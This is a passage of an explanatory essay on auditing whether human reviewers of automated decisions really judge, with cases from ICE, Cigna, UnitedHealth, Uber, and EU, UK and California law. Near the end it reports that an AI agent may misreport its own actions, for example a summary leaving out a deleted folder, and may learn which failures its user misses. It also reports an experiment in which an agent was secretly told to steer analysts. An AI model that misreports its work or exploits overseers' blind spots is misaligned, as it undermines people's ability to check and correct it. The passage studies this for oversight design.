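ICE denied having a no-release policy and pointed out that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in fiscal year 2019 had a criminal conviction or pending charges. Hellerstein replied that this could explain a high rate of detention but not a sudden jump, because ICE hadn't alleged that the share of such people changed markedly around 2017. He found that the plaintiffs would likely prove the policy existed, and he ordered the office to stop applying stricter standards than it had used before June 2017. The finding was preliminary, and the case never went to a full trial.

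The court's figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the program, since the office could have become stricter for other reasons at the same time. Hausman, who had analysed the data for the plaintiffs as a doctoral student, later isolated the program's effect by looking for a sudden change in decisions at the date of the change. Slower trends, such as a gradual shift in who was arrested, wouldn't produce one. He found that the chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. He couldn't separate the effect of removing the recommendation from that of changes ICE made to the risk scores at the same time.

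Officers had overridden the program's "release" recommendations well over half the time, but they almost never overrode "detain". After the program stopped recommending release, officers disagreed with it slightly more often, and Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they ordered release. An audit of the rules would have found that every officer had the power to release people, but seeing how little that power affected the outcome required following officers' decisions past the supervisor to the final result.

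The two sides settled in March 2022, with no admission of wrongdoing. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required the New York office to tell its officers that the program "is not the final decisionmaker" and that release was always an option in cases of this kind. The office also had to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a quarterly spreadsheet recording, for each person, the program's recommendation, whether the officer agreed, whether the supervisor agreed, and the final decision. An auditor of the benefits office would want the same columns, because they show at which step a human answer gets lost.

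The instruction doesn't seem to have made any difference. In August 2025 the same judge found that the office had not complied with the settlement. By his figures, reported in Newsday, only 0.8% of cases from March 2022 to February 2025 ended in release and 0.4% had a bond set. He ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the organisations that had sued, according to City Limits. Monitoring under the settlement will also be extended by a day for every day that ICE fails to comply, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

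### Testing YouTube's buttons from outside

YouTube viewers can press "dislike", "not interested" or "don't recommend channel" on videos they don't want. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested the effect of these buttons without access to YouTube's code. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added its own button for rejecting a video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of the site's feedback signals or, for a comparison group, nothing. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos to each group.

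This is a flip test on a live system. The most effective signal, "don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of the unwanted recommendations that the comparison group received. Removing the video from the viewer's history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. That is a fair point about what YouTube promises, but a viewer who presses "not interested" probably hopes for more than an 11% reduction.

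A later audit by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), had very different results. It used automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly tried one way of getting rid of it. "Not interested" worked best, removing on average 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

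YouTube may have changed the buttons between the two audits, but the methods also differ enough to explain much of the gap. An automated account that has watched one topic and then repeatedly rejects it sends a far clearer signal than a person with years of mixed viewing who occasionally presses a button. The 88% is closer to what the button can do, but the 11% is more relevant to whether the feedback is a token because it better reflects what happened for ordinary viewers. Similarly, we can't infer much about the people with 40 points from the benefits reviewer's influence over the 40 borderline claims.

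## How to test whether the reviewer really judges

A flip test can't detect rubber-stamping, so an auditor also has to look at the reviewer's working conditions and at what she does when the software is wrong.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what she would need. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions:

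- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and follow through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

On their account, anyone who meets the first three is morally responsible for what happens. A reviewer who has no time to understand a case is therefore ineffective but not to blame, while one who has the time and power but doesn't make the effort is to blame.

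Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague how much power or knowledge a reviewer needs, because it depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need only a stop button, while someone checking university applications has to be able to reject the software's recommendation. An auditor has to be more specific, and can start with facts the deployer should have on file.

| Condition | What to check | In the invented office |
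|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether a disagreement changes the final result | A yes adds 5 points, which matters only near the cutoff |
| Epistemic access | Seconds per case, and the evidence she opens | 28.8 seconds |
| Self-control | Length of shift, breaks, monotony | Eight hours, 1,000 similar claims |
| Fitting intentions | What disagreeing costs her | Nobody knows until somebody asks her and her manager |

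The conditions affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on people overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash, than those with one. This shows how they felt rather than what they knew, but a reviewer who feels little connection to the outcome may well stop trying to understand the cases.

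*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers deployers and auditors a template for documenting all this. A completed template describes the arrangement the deployer intended, so an auditor still has to compare it with the logs.

### Seconds per case

An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so in 28.8 seconds the reviewer can read about 115 words. A one-page letter of 300 words takes 75 seconds. If every claimant sent one and she did nothing but read, she could finish 384 in an eight-hour day, so she can't have read at least 616 of the letters to the end.

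An outsider can calculate how much time a reviewer has per claim without seeing the software or meeting her. The result is only an upper limit on the time spent judging, since a reviewer with ten minutes per claim may spend nine of them on something else.

A quick decision can still involve judgement. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when a worker hits the stop button because a robot is milliseconds from injuring someone. A clerk can also see at a glance that a form has no signature. The auditor needs to compare the time a reviewer takes with the question the reviewer has to answer.

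The best-known example of very short reviews comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the treatment on a bill matched a diagnosis the company would pay for, and passed mismatches to company doctors, who could refuse them in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents obtained by the reporters, the doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

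That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. If the 1.2-second average is accurate, the doctors had time to consider at most a small fraction of the refusals. It doesn't prove that no doctor ever opened a file, because the average would be the same if they had spent two minutes on one request in every hundred and no time on the others. An auditor should ask for the time spent on each case, which shows how many reviews were too short for a doctor to have read the evidence.

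Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology for common, inexpensive procedures, and said that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. This defence is about how much was at stake, not whether a doctor judged each request. Policyholders sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge decides whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling doesn't establish how the doctors worked.

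In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender during the war in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently. If the officer's account is right, he was mainly judging whether the target was a man, which is much easier than judging whether he was a militant.

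### Evidence that stays closed

More time helps only if the reviewer spends it on the evidence. In an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, described in Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), participants played loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans with the help of an AI system. They could ask why the system rated one applicant as riskier than another, and the answer might have revealed that race or gender had affected the rating. Participants often chose not to find out, and did so more often when their bonuses depended on repayment.

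An auditor who checked only whether an explanation was available would have approved this system. Logging which documents reviewers open is a better test, though a reviewer may open a file without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, since one who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. In the benefits office, the auditor could compare how often the reviewer opens the medical file when a claimant is about to lose everything with how often she opens it when only a few pounds are at stake.

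### How strongly the machine's answer pulls

A reviewer can have plenty of time and evidence and still suffer from automation bias. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely when the system is reliable, because the reviewer then has good reason to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit can turn into what Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Severe failures may be too rare to correct the habit, so people may first notice the gap in a case that matters.

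To measure how much a recommendation influences people, an auditor needs to know what they would have decided without it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, made this comparison in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers, screened 48 entries to a global health competition and decided whether each should advance to the next round. OpenAI's GPT-4 had recommended passing or failing each entry. Evaluators saw no recommendation for some decisions, the recommendation alone for others, and the recommendation with a written rationale for the rest.

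Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. A rationale for the AI's recommendation made no significant difference when the criterion was factual, but when it was a matter of opinion, evaluators followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one. The experts were just as susceptible as the volunteers.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, analysed 3,002 decisions and found that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, reports that evaluators agreed with the recommendation about 75% of the time when they saw it and 54% of the time when they didn't. So of every 75 agreements, roughly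 54 would have happened anyway and 21 were due to the recommendation.

Lane and colleagues measured the evaluators against the judgement of four experts. By that standard, following the machine more often didn't make the evaluators worse overall, and those who saw bare recommendations did better than those who worked alone. Adding a rationale made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation but didn't improve their decisions further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) covers the newest version of Lane and colleagues' paper, in which the rationales also led evaluators to reject more entries that the experts would have let through. The rationales did this by suppressing "productive overrides", in which a person notices that a recommendation is wrong and goes against it.

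Pan (2026) concludes in *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* that the human in the loop had become a rubber stamp in the Harvard study. That is too strong, because participants went against the recommendation a quarter of the time. The benchmark is also uncertain, because nobody yet knows which of these early ideas will work, and four experts may share a taste for conventional ones. GPT-4 is far behind current models, which argue more persuasively but are also right more often, so the effect may be much larger or smaller now.

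Any deployer can copy the method, though. Suppose the benefits office rebuilds its system so that the software recommends paying or refusing and the reviewer decides. The office could hide the recommendation from her on 100 randomly chosen claims a day. If she agrees with the software on 80% of those claims and on 99% of the others, seeing the recommendation changes her decision on about 19 claims in every 100. The office would still have to find out whether those changes make her decisions better or worse.

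### What it costs her to disagree

This question is central to a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days of nursing-home care a patient would need after leaving hospital. The estates of two patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the program to override doctors and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from its predictions. The health-news outlet STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%.

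If the program predicts 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so a case manager who thought the patient needed one more day would miss the target by approving it. If managers applied the target to her average, she could give one patient an extra day only by taking days from others. Either way, she could be formally free to disagree with every prediction and still find it almost impossible to do so.

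UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide and that the company doesn't base coverage decisions on it. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed. As in the Cigna case, he was ruling on the pleadings and did not decide whether the pressure existed. The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, and many people have repeated that figure as the program's error rate. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to, so the true error rate could be far lower.

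Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report for each override may lead people to let a wrong result stand. Suppose the benefits reviewer can agree with one click but has to fill in a four-minute form to disagree. At 28.8 seconds a claim, each disagreement uses up the time for about eight other claims. Asking for reasons can make people more attentive, so the form may be worth keeping, but then the reviewer needs a lower quota on days when she disagrees a lot.

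The reviewer's other duties can also give her the wrong aims. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who has to watch for unfairness in a hiring system and also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she has a reason to overlook it.

The more reliable an AI system is, the more it may cost to motivate people to check it, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. As a simplified example, suppose a reviewer wants £1 for the effort of checking a claim properly, and the office rewards her only for each error she finds. If the software makes an error in one claim out of 20, the reward has to be at least £20. If it makes one in 1,000, the reward has to be at least £1,000. People also work from conscience and habit,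 so the office may not need to pay so much, but it can't count on rare errors to keep a reviewer interested. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment that the Harvard Business School AI Institute cites as a case of over-reliance, professional recruiters with a better AI system put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with a worse one.

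### Why the override rate settles so little

Many deployers would check the override rate first because it is easy to compute, but it can be nearly the same for a reviewer who judges and one who overrides at random. Suppose the rebuilt office handles 10,000 claims in ten working days, and the software makes the wrong recommendation on 500 of them. One reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrules 1% of the correct recommendations, which makes 395 overrides. Another overrides 4% of all recommendations at random, which makes about 400.

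| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects | 300 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations she overrules | 95 | 380 |
| Total overrides | 395 | 400 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 76% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 295 | 860 |

The two override rates are nearly the same, at 3.95% and 4%. But the careful reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 295, while the random one raises it to 860, which leaves claimants worse off than if there were no reviewer.

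A low override rate is no easier to interpret. If the software made only 50 errors in 10,000 claims, a perfect reviewer would override it 50 times, a rate of 0.5%. A reviewer who faced the original 500 errors and caught 50 of them would have the same rate, and all her overrides would be right, even though she let 450 errors through. So an auditor can't judge a reviewer by the share of her overrides that are right without also knowing how many errors there were to catch.

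A higher override rate isn't an improvement in itself. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI system's explanations highlighted either gender or factors relevant to the task. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when they saw gender mentioned, because they suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate. Sterz and colleagues add that people in badly designed jobs may overrule a system just to feel needed.

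The override rate is more useful for comparing a reviewer with herself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking whether her rate of disagreement falls over time, or whether her review time drops while her approval rate stays the same. If claims come to the benefits reviewer in random order, the software is as likely to be wrong late in the day as early. If she overrides 6% of recommendations in the first hour and 1% in the last, day after day, she is either too quick to overrule in the morning or, more probably, too tired to notice errors by the afternoon.

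### Planted errors

The careful reviewer catches more errors than the random one, but the office can't count the errors in its real claims because it doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. It can instead add test claims with recommendations it knows are wrong, after telling staff in general terms that it does this. If it adds 60, the careful reviewer will catch about 36 and the random one about 2.

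Chance will rarely make the careful reviewer and the random one score alike. In 95 tests out of 100, the careful reviewer would catch between 29 and 43 of the 60 planted errors, while the random one would catch more than 6 only about once in 100 tests. With 60 planted errors, the test is less reliable for finer distinctions. A score of 36 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 47% to 71%, so the office shouldn't use these scores to rank two decent reviewers.

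A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 60, so the office also needs planted claims where it knows the recommendation is right. If it adds 60 of those, the careful reviewer will probably overrule at most one, while the reviewer who rejects everything will overrule them all.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If they are all typos, such as a rent of £60,000 a month, a reviewer could catch every one and still fail to notice that the software had misread a medical letter. Errors found in past appeals, with the names changed, are a good source, though they will under-represent claimants who don't appeal.

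Planting too many errors can also distort the test. If the software errs on 500 claims in 10,000, another 60 errors make little difference to what the reviewer sees, but if it errs on only 10, they raise the total sevenfold. She may then become more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how well she normally catches errors. With very reliable software, the office may have to plant only a few errors a month and wait longer for a result.

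Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such measures are a form of workplace surveillance and are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. If the reviewer's pay depends on catching planted errors, she will learn to spot the planted ones. Mitchell's team suggests that missing a planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. This also makes the results more reliable, since she has less reason to game the test.

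### People who approve what AI agents do

AI agents have turned millions of people into reviewers, usually without training. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Like an override rate, that figure taken alone doesn't show whether users refused the right requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 5 of which would do damage, and its user refuses 70. An attentive user's refusals would include all 5, but a user who refused 70 at random would have about a 70% chance of stopping none of them.

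Anthropic also reported that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be better oversight than clicking through prompts. Or they may have been giving the agent harder tasks that needed more correction. To decide between these explanations, Anthropic would have to know which bad actions the users missed.

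Mitchell and colleagues describe shortcuts that experienced developers take with such agents, including treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both habits save time and will usually be harmless, so they are hard to detect from approvals.

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin measured how much an agent shapes the judgement of the person supervising it, in an experiment reported in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Fifty analysts with experience of working out causes from data used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options. For every decision, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one option, chosen at random. The agent had to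 argue for it without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case switched 60% of the time when it backed the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The agent had less influence on their final recommendation about whether to expand the programme, which depended more on the numerical results. When the agent favoured expansion to all farms, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% when it didn't.

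Both options were reasonable, so analysts who followed the agent weren't making mistakes. Random assignment revealed the agent's influence, which planted errors would have missed. It also helps show that reviewers' own accounts are weak evidence. Afterwards, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. In their written answers, 77% used arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where those arguments came from.

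Some of this deference may be sensible. Only 3 of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of the 11 who had chosen to work without one. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the agent can't be credited with the whole difference. But an agent that helps people avoid serious errors can also make decisions that were meant to rest on their own judgement, so a deployer that relies on human approval should measure both effects.

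Planted errors can also test whether a user really judges an agent's work, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent can give a misleading account of its own actions and may learn which failures its user tends to miss. For example, if an agent's summary leaves out that it deleted a folder, a user who reads the summary carefully and approves the step has judged well, but from misleading information. An auditor should therefore put some of the planted errors only in the raw record of the agent's actions and check whether the user ever looks there.

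## How the law tells real review from token review

Under most data-protection law, a decision is either solely automated or it isn't, and the rights of the person it affects depend on which. An auditor can report that a reviewer's answers affect 4% of outcomes, or that she catches 60% of the errors shown to her, but a judge usually has to use findings like these to answer yes or no.

### Why a nominal reviewer is worth having

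The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions with serious effects, even if nobody invokes it. Software may take such a decision only if a contract makes that necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person affected has explicitly consented. The deployer must then provide safeguards, such as a way to bring in a human and contest the decision, and "meaningful information about the logic involved".

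The rest of the GDPR still applies once a person takes part in the decision, but the ban and most of these duties do not, which can save an organisation a lot of money.

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly because its software had cut off drivers for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber is appealing and says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) dates the conduct from 2018 to 2022. Employing forty clerks at €50,000 a year to review the decisions would have cost €8 million over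 four years, about 1% of the fine. If those clerks had only clicked "confirm", the drivers would have been no better off, but Uber would have had a defence to argue.

Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a deployer can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

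The Dutch authority went a little further in a draft it opened for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land, it wants reviewers to have the power to overrule the software and to use it when a case warrants it. The second condition is harder to check, because an investigator has to know which cases warranted overruling the software.

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

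The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people like OQ would be left without an explanation. SCHUFA would owe none because it hadn't taken the decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

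A conscientious bank employee may have signed OQ's refusal, but the Court didn't examine what anyone at the bank did. It considered how far the refusal depended on the score, so a company that sells scores can't rely on a human being involved later in the process.

A weakness in this reasoning is that a bank's staff may check the scores and still follow them in almost all cases, because the scores are nearly always right. A lender could also have its employees overrule scores at random now and then, which would make the lender look less dependent on SCHUFA even though nobody had exercised any judgement.

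It is also unclear how far the ruling reaches. The Court tied its argument about the gap to a situation with three parties. In the invented benefits office, the same organisation calculates the score and makes the decision, so it could explain both. A court could still find that the office draws strongly on its own software, but it would probably want to know more about what the reviewer does.

### Drivers whom nobody contacted

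Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked directly at the human role in Uber's decision to permanently close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that its software, which used dozens of rules, only took the first step, and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. Its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts besides the software's information, according to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati. On paper, this was a better review than many.

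The court wanted to know what the team had done, but Uber didn't explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Cracow, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which staff had talked to a blocked driver and based the decision on that conversation. Uber had therefore not shown that the review was much more than a "purely symbolic act", and the court held that the three decisions were solely automated and broke Article 22.

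The other driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account. The court found this enough to make it plausible that a human had really been involved.

An interview shows that somebody listened, which matters if people have a moral claim to a human decision, but it is imperfect evidence of real review. Uber could have interviewed the driver and closed the account whatever the driver said, and a careful analyst can spot a false alarm in the trip records without phoning anyone. Uber lost largely because it couldn't show what its staff had done. In 2021 a lower court had accepted Uber's account of its risk team. The last paragraph of WageIndicator's summary reports the opposite result from the rest and seems to describe that earlier judgment.

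The court also ordered Uber to give the other three drivers information about the automated decisions, but it refused the interviewed driver's request. Metikoš's (2023) commentary on the ruling, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. In 2020, Austria's data-protection authority had upheld a request about a decision that wasn't fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian view, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. Under the Dutch view, a driver whom Uber interviews may end up knowing less about why the software flagged them than a driver it never spoke to.

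The EU's AI Act has since filled part of this gap. It gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that deployers base on most kinds of high-risk AI system, whether or not a human took part.

The drivers won the right to information, but a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

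### Britain and California write the test into law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since rewritten Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same words now apply to the police, through *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act. British courts therefore don't have to decide, as the Amsterdam court did, whether a decision is still "solely" automated when a person is involved but contributes nothing.

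The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) states that organisations may take solely automated decisions, subject to restrictions that mainly concern sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and bring in a human.

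A British company can now automate many decisions openly, so it has less reason to hire a reviewer for show, but the people affected have lost the general ban on solely automated decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 to let software decide alone even where a human could have made the decision. A draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the campaign group EDRi.

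The ICO's draft is more specific than the European guidelines about what the reviewer has to do. The reviewer should consider the decision while it can still be changed, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. This has to happen for every decision, because any that spot checks miss have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved, which might have helped Uber in Amsterdam.

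The draft criteria don't cover how long a review takes. The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is a human-resources manager who reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness. A five-second review would fit this example. Five seconds may be long enough to judge lateness, but a deployer with a target of 1,000 claims a day could read the criteria and believe that it complies.

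The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026). The ICO says it will withdraw the older guidance once it has finalised the new version. Courts will ultimately decide what the Act means, and they may disagree with the ICO.

On the same day as the draft, the ICO reported on recruitment, having spoken with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably taking solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is, but the mistake is easy to make. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applications and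 a recruiter reads the top 50. She may judge those 50 carefully and sincerely believe that she chose the new employee, but the software alone rejected the other 950.

California approved its own definition in September 2025, in rules that gave businesses until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing and jobs. They don't apply if the person who decides knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that was a key factor in a human's decision, which is close to the European idea of drawing strongly on a score. The final version left this out, so a business whose reviewer meets these conditions is exempt even if she follows the software nearly every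 time.

### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

Article 14 of the AI Act, which is due to apply to most high-risk systems from December 2027, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to notice when something goes wrong, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

Baum and Laux argue that this makes the two laws differ in kind. As worded, Article 22 of the GDPR is about whether a person was part of the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act is about whether a person could oversee the system that produced it. In their terms, a gate is enough for Article 22, but Article 14 needs a working switch. A clerk who must click "approve" on every claim, and never reads one, is part of every decision but oversees nothing. A supervisor who watches the results, and can halt the software or reverse a decision before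 it takes effect, may oversee it very well. But she takes no part in the decisions she leaves alone, so those remain solely automated.

The clerk example is the weaker half of the argument because regulators and the Amsterdam court already treat a rubber stamp as no involvement. Her approval appears to satisfy Article 22 only until someone investigates. The supervisor example is stronger, and the ICO's rule on spot checks supports it for Britain. A deployer could appoint an excellent overseer and comply with the AI Act but still break the GDPR.

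One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that she would be checking a process she is part of. A reviewer who has approved 300 refusals this week has a reason not to notice that the software treats disabled claimants badly.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who oversee AI, and may leave oversight an empty shell. Their worry is fair where a manager gives an employee a system she can't understand. But Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it. That means a system no ordinary person could oversee would arguably break the law, though no court has yet had to decide this.

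Schwemer and Koivisto also point out that EU law often involves a human only after an automated decision. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove a post automatically as long as qualified staff are involved in handling any complaint about the removal. Human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR similarly comes after the automated decision. A deployer can make this later review token too, and the person complaining may then believe they have used up their one chance of a human judgement.

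### The benefits office under two tests

In the office as first described, a yes adds 5 points and claimants need 60. Under the ICO's draft criteria, the office's software probably does take decisions, because it evaluates each claimant's circumstances to produce a score, and the ICO uses automatic assessment of a social security benefit as an example of a solely automated decision. The office might argue that the software takes no decisions because people chose the cutoff. The ICO does accept that a machine isn't deciding anything if it only applies a simple human rule, such as which payment cards a shop takes, but this software also produces the score to which the cutoff applies.

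The reviewer answers before the software closes the claim, so the timing is right. However, she can't influence the outcome of 960 of the day's 1,000 claims. The criteria apply to each decision, so those 960 are solely automated, even though she can change the result of the other 40. In the 28.8 seconds she has per claim, she can't finish reading a one-page letter, so she can hardly take account of the relevant data for those 40. Some of them may still be simple enough to pass.

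So the office would have to tell nearly all its claimants that software decided their claims, and provide the safeguards. Many of the letters are about illness, and health information is sensitive data, so the office would probably also need a law that requires or authorises it to automate these decisions. Its standard assurance that a member of staff considers every claim would be evidence against the office.

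Article 14 would also apply if the software counts as AI, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess benefit claims as high-risk. The reviewer can't reverse a refusal of someone with 40 points or stop the software, and nobody else in the office has that job. The office therefore fails Article 14's test for all 1,000 claims.

Repairing the office for one law doesn't necessarily repair it for the other.

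| Version of the office | Person takes part in each decision | Person can oversee the system |
|---|---|---|
| As first described | No for 960 claims, doubtful for 40 | No |
| Reviewers decide every claim, with time to read it | Yes | Doubtful |
| Software decides, and a supervisor can halt it or reverse any result before payment | No | Probably |

The second version is doubtful because each reviewer sees only her own claims. If the software starts to misread one kind of medical letter, 30 reviewers might each see one odd recommendation a week, correct it and think no more about it. Somebody has to see all 30 recommendations to realise the software is at fault.

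### Whom the rules protect

All these rights belong to the person the decision is about, who can contest it, ask for information, complain to the regulator or sue. The reviewer appears in the rules mainly as a condition that the deployer has to meet. The requirements about training and authority help her while the deployer follows them, but if it ignores them, the claimant is the one with a claim against it.

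The worker in the office with the unread field could answer questions for a year, and these rules would give her no right to learn that nobody used the answers. She might be able to get a copy of her clicks, as data about her, but that wouldn't tell her what the software did with them. Employment law is unlikely to help much, since employers are generally free to pay people for pointless work. Similarly, in the lawsuit over nH Predict, the patients' estates are suing, not the staff who were allegedly punished for disagreeing.

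At least one law protects reviewers who disagree with the software. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers companies such as Uber that manage workers through an app. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the authority to override the systems' decisions, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. But the directive doesn't entitle them to know whether the company uses their answers.

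## What to do about a token review

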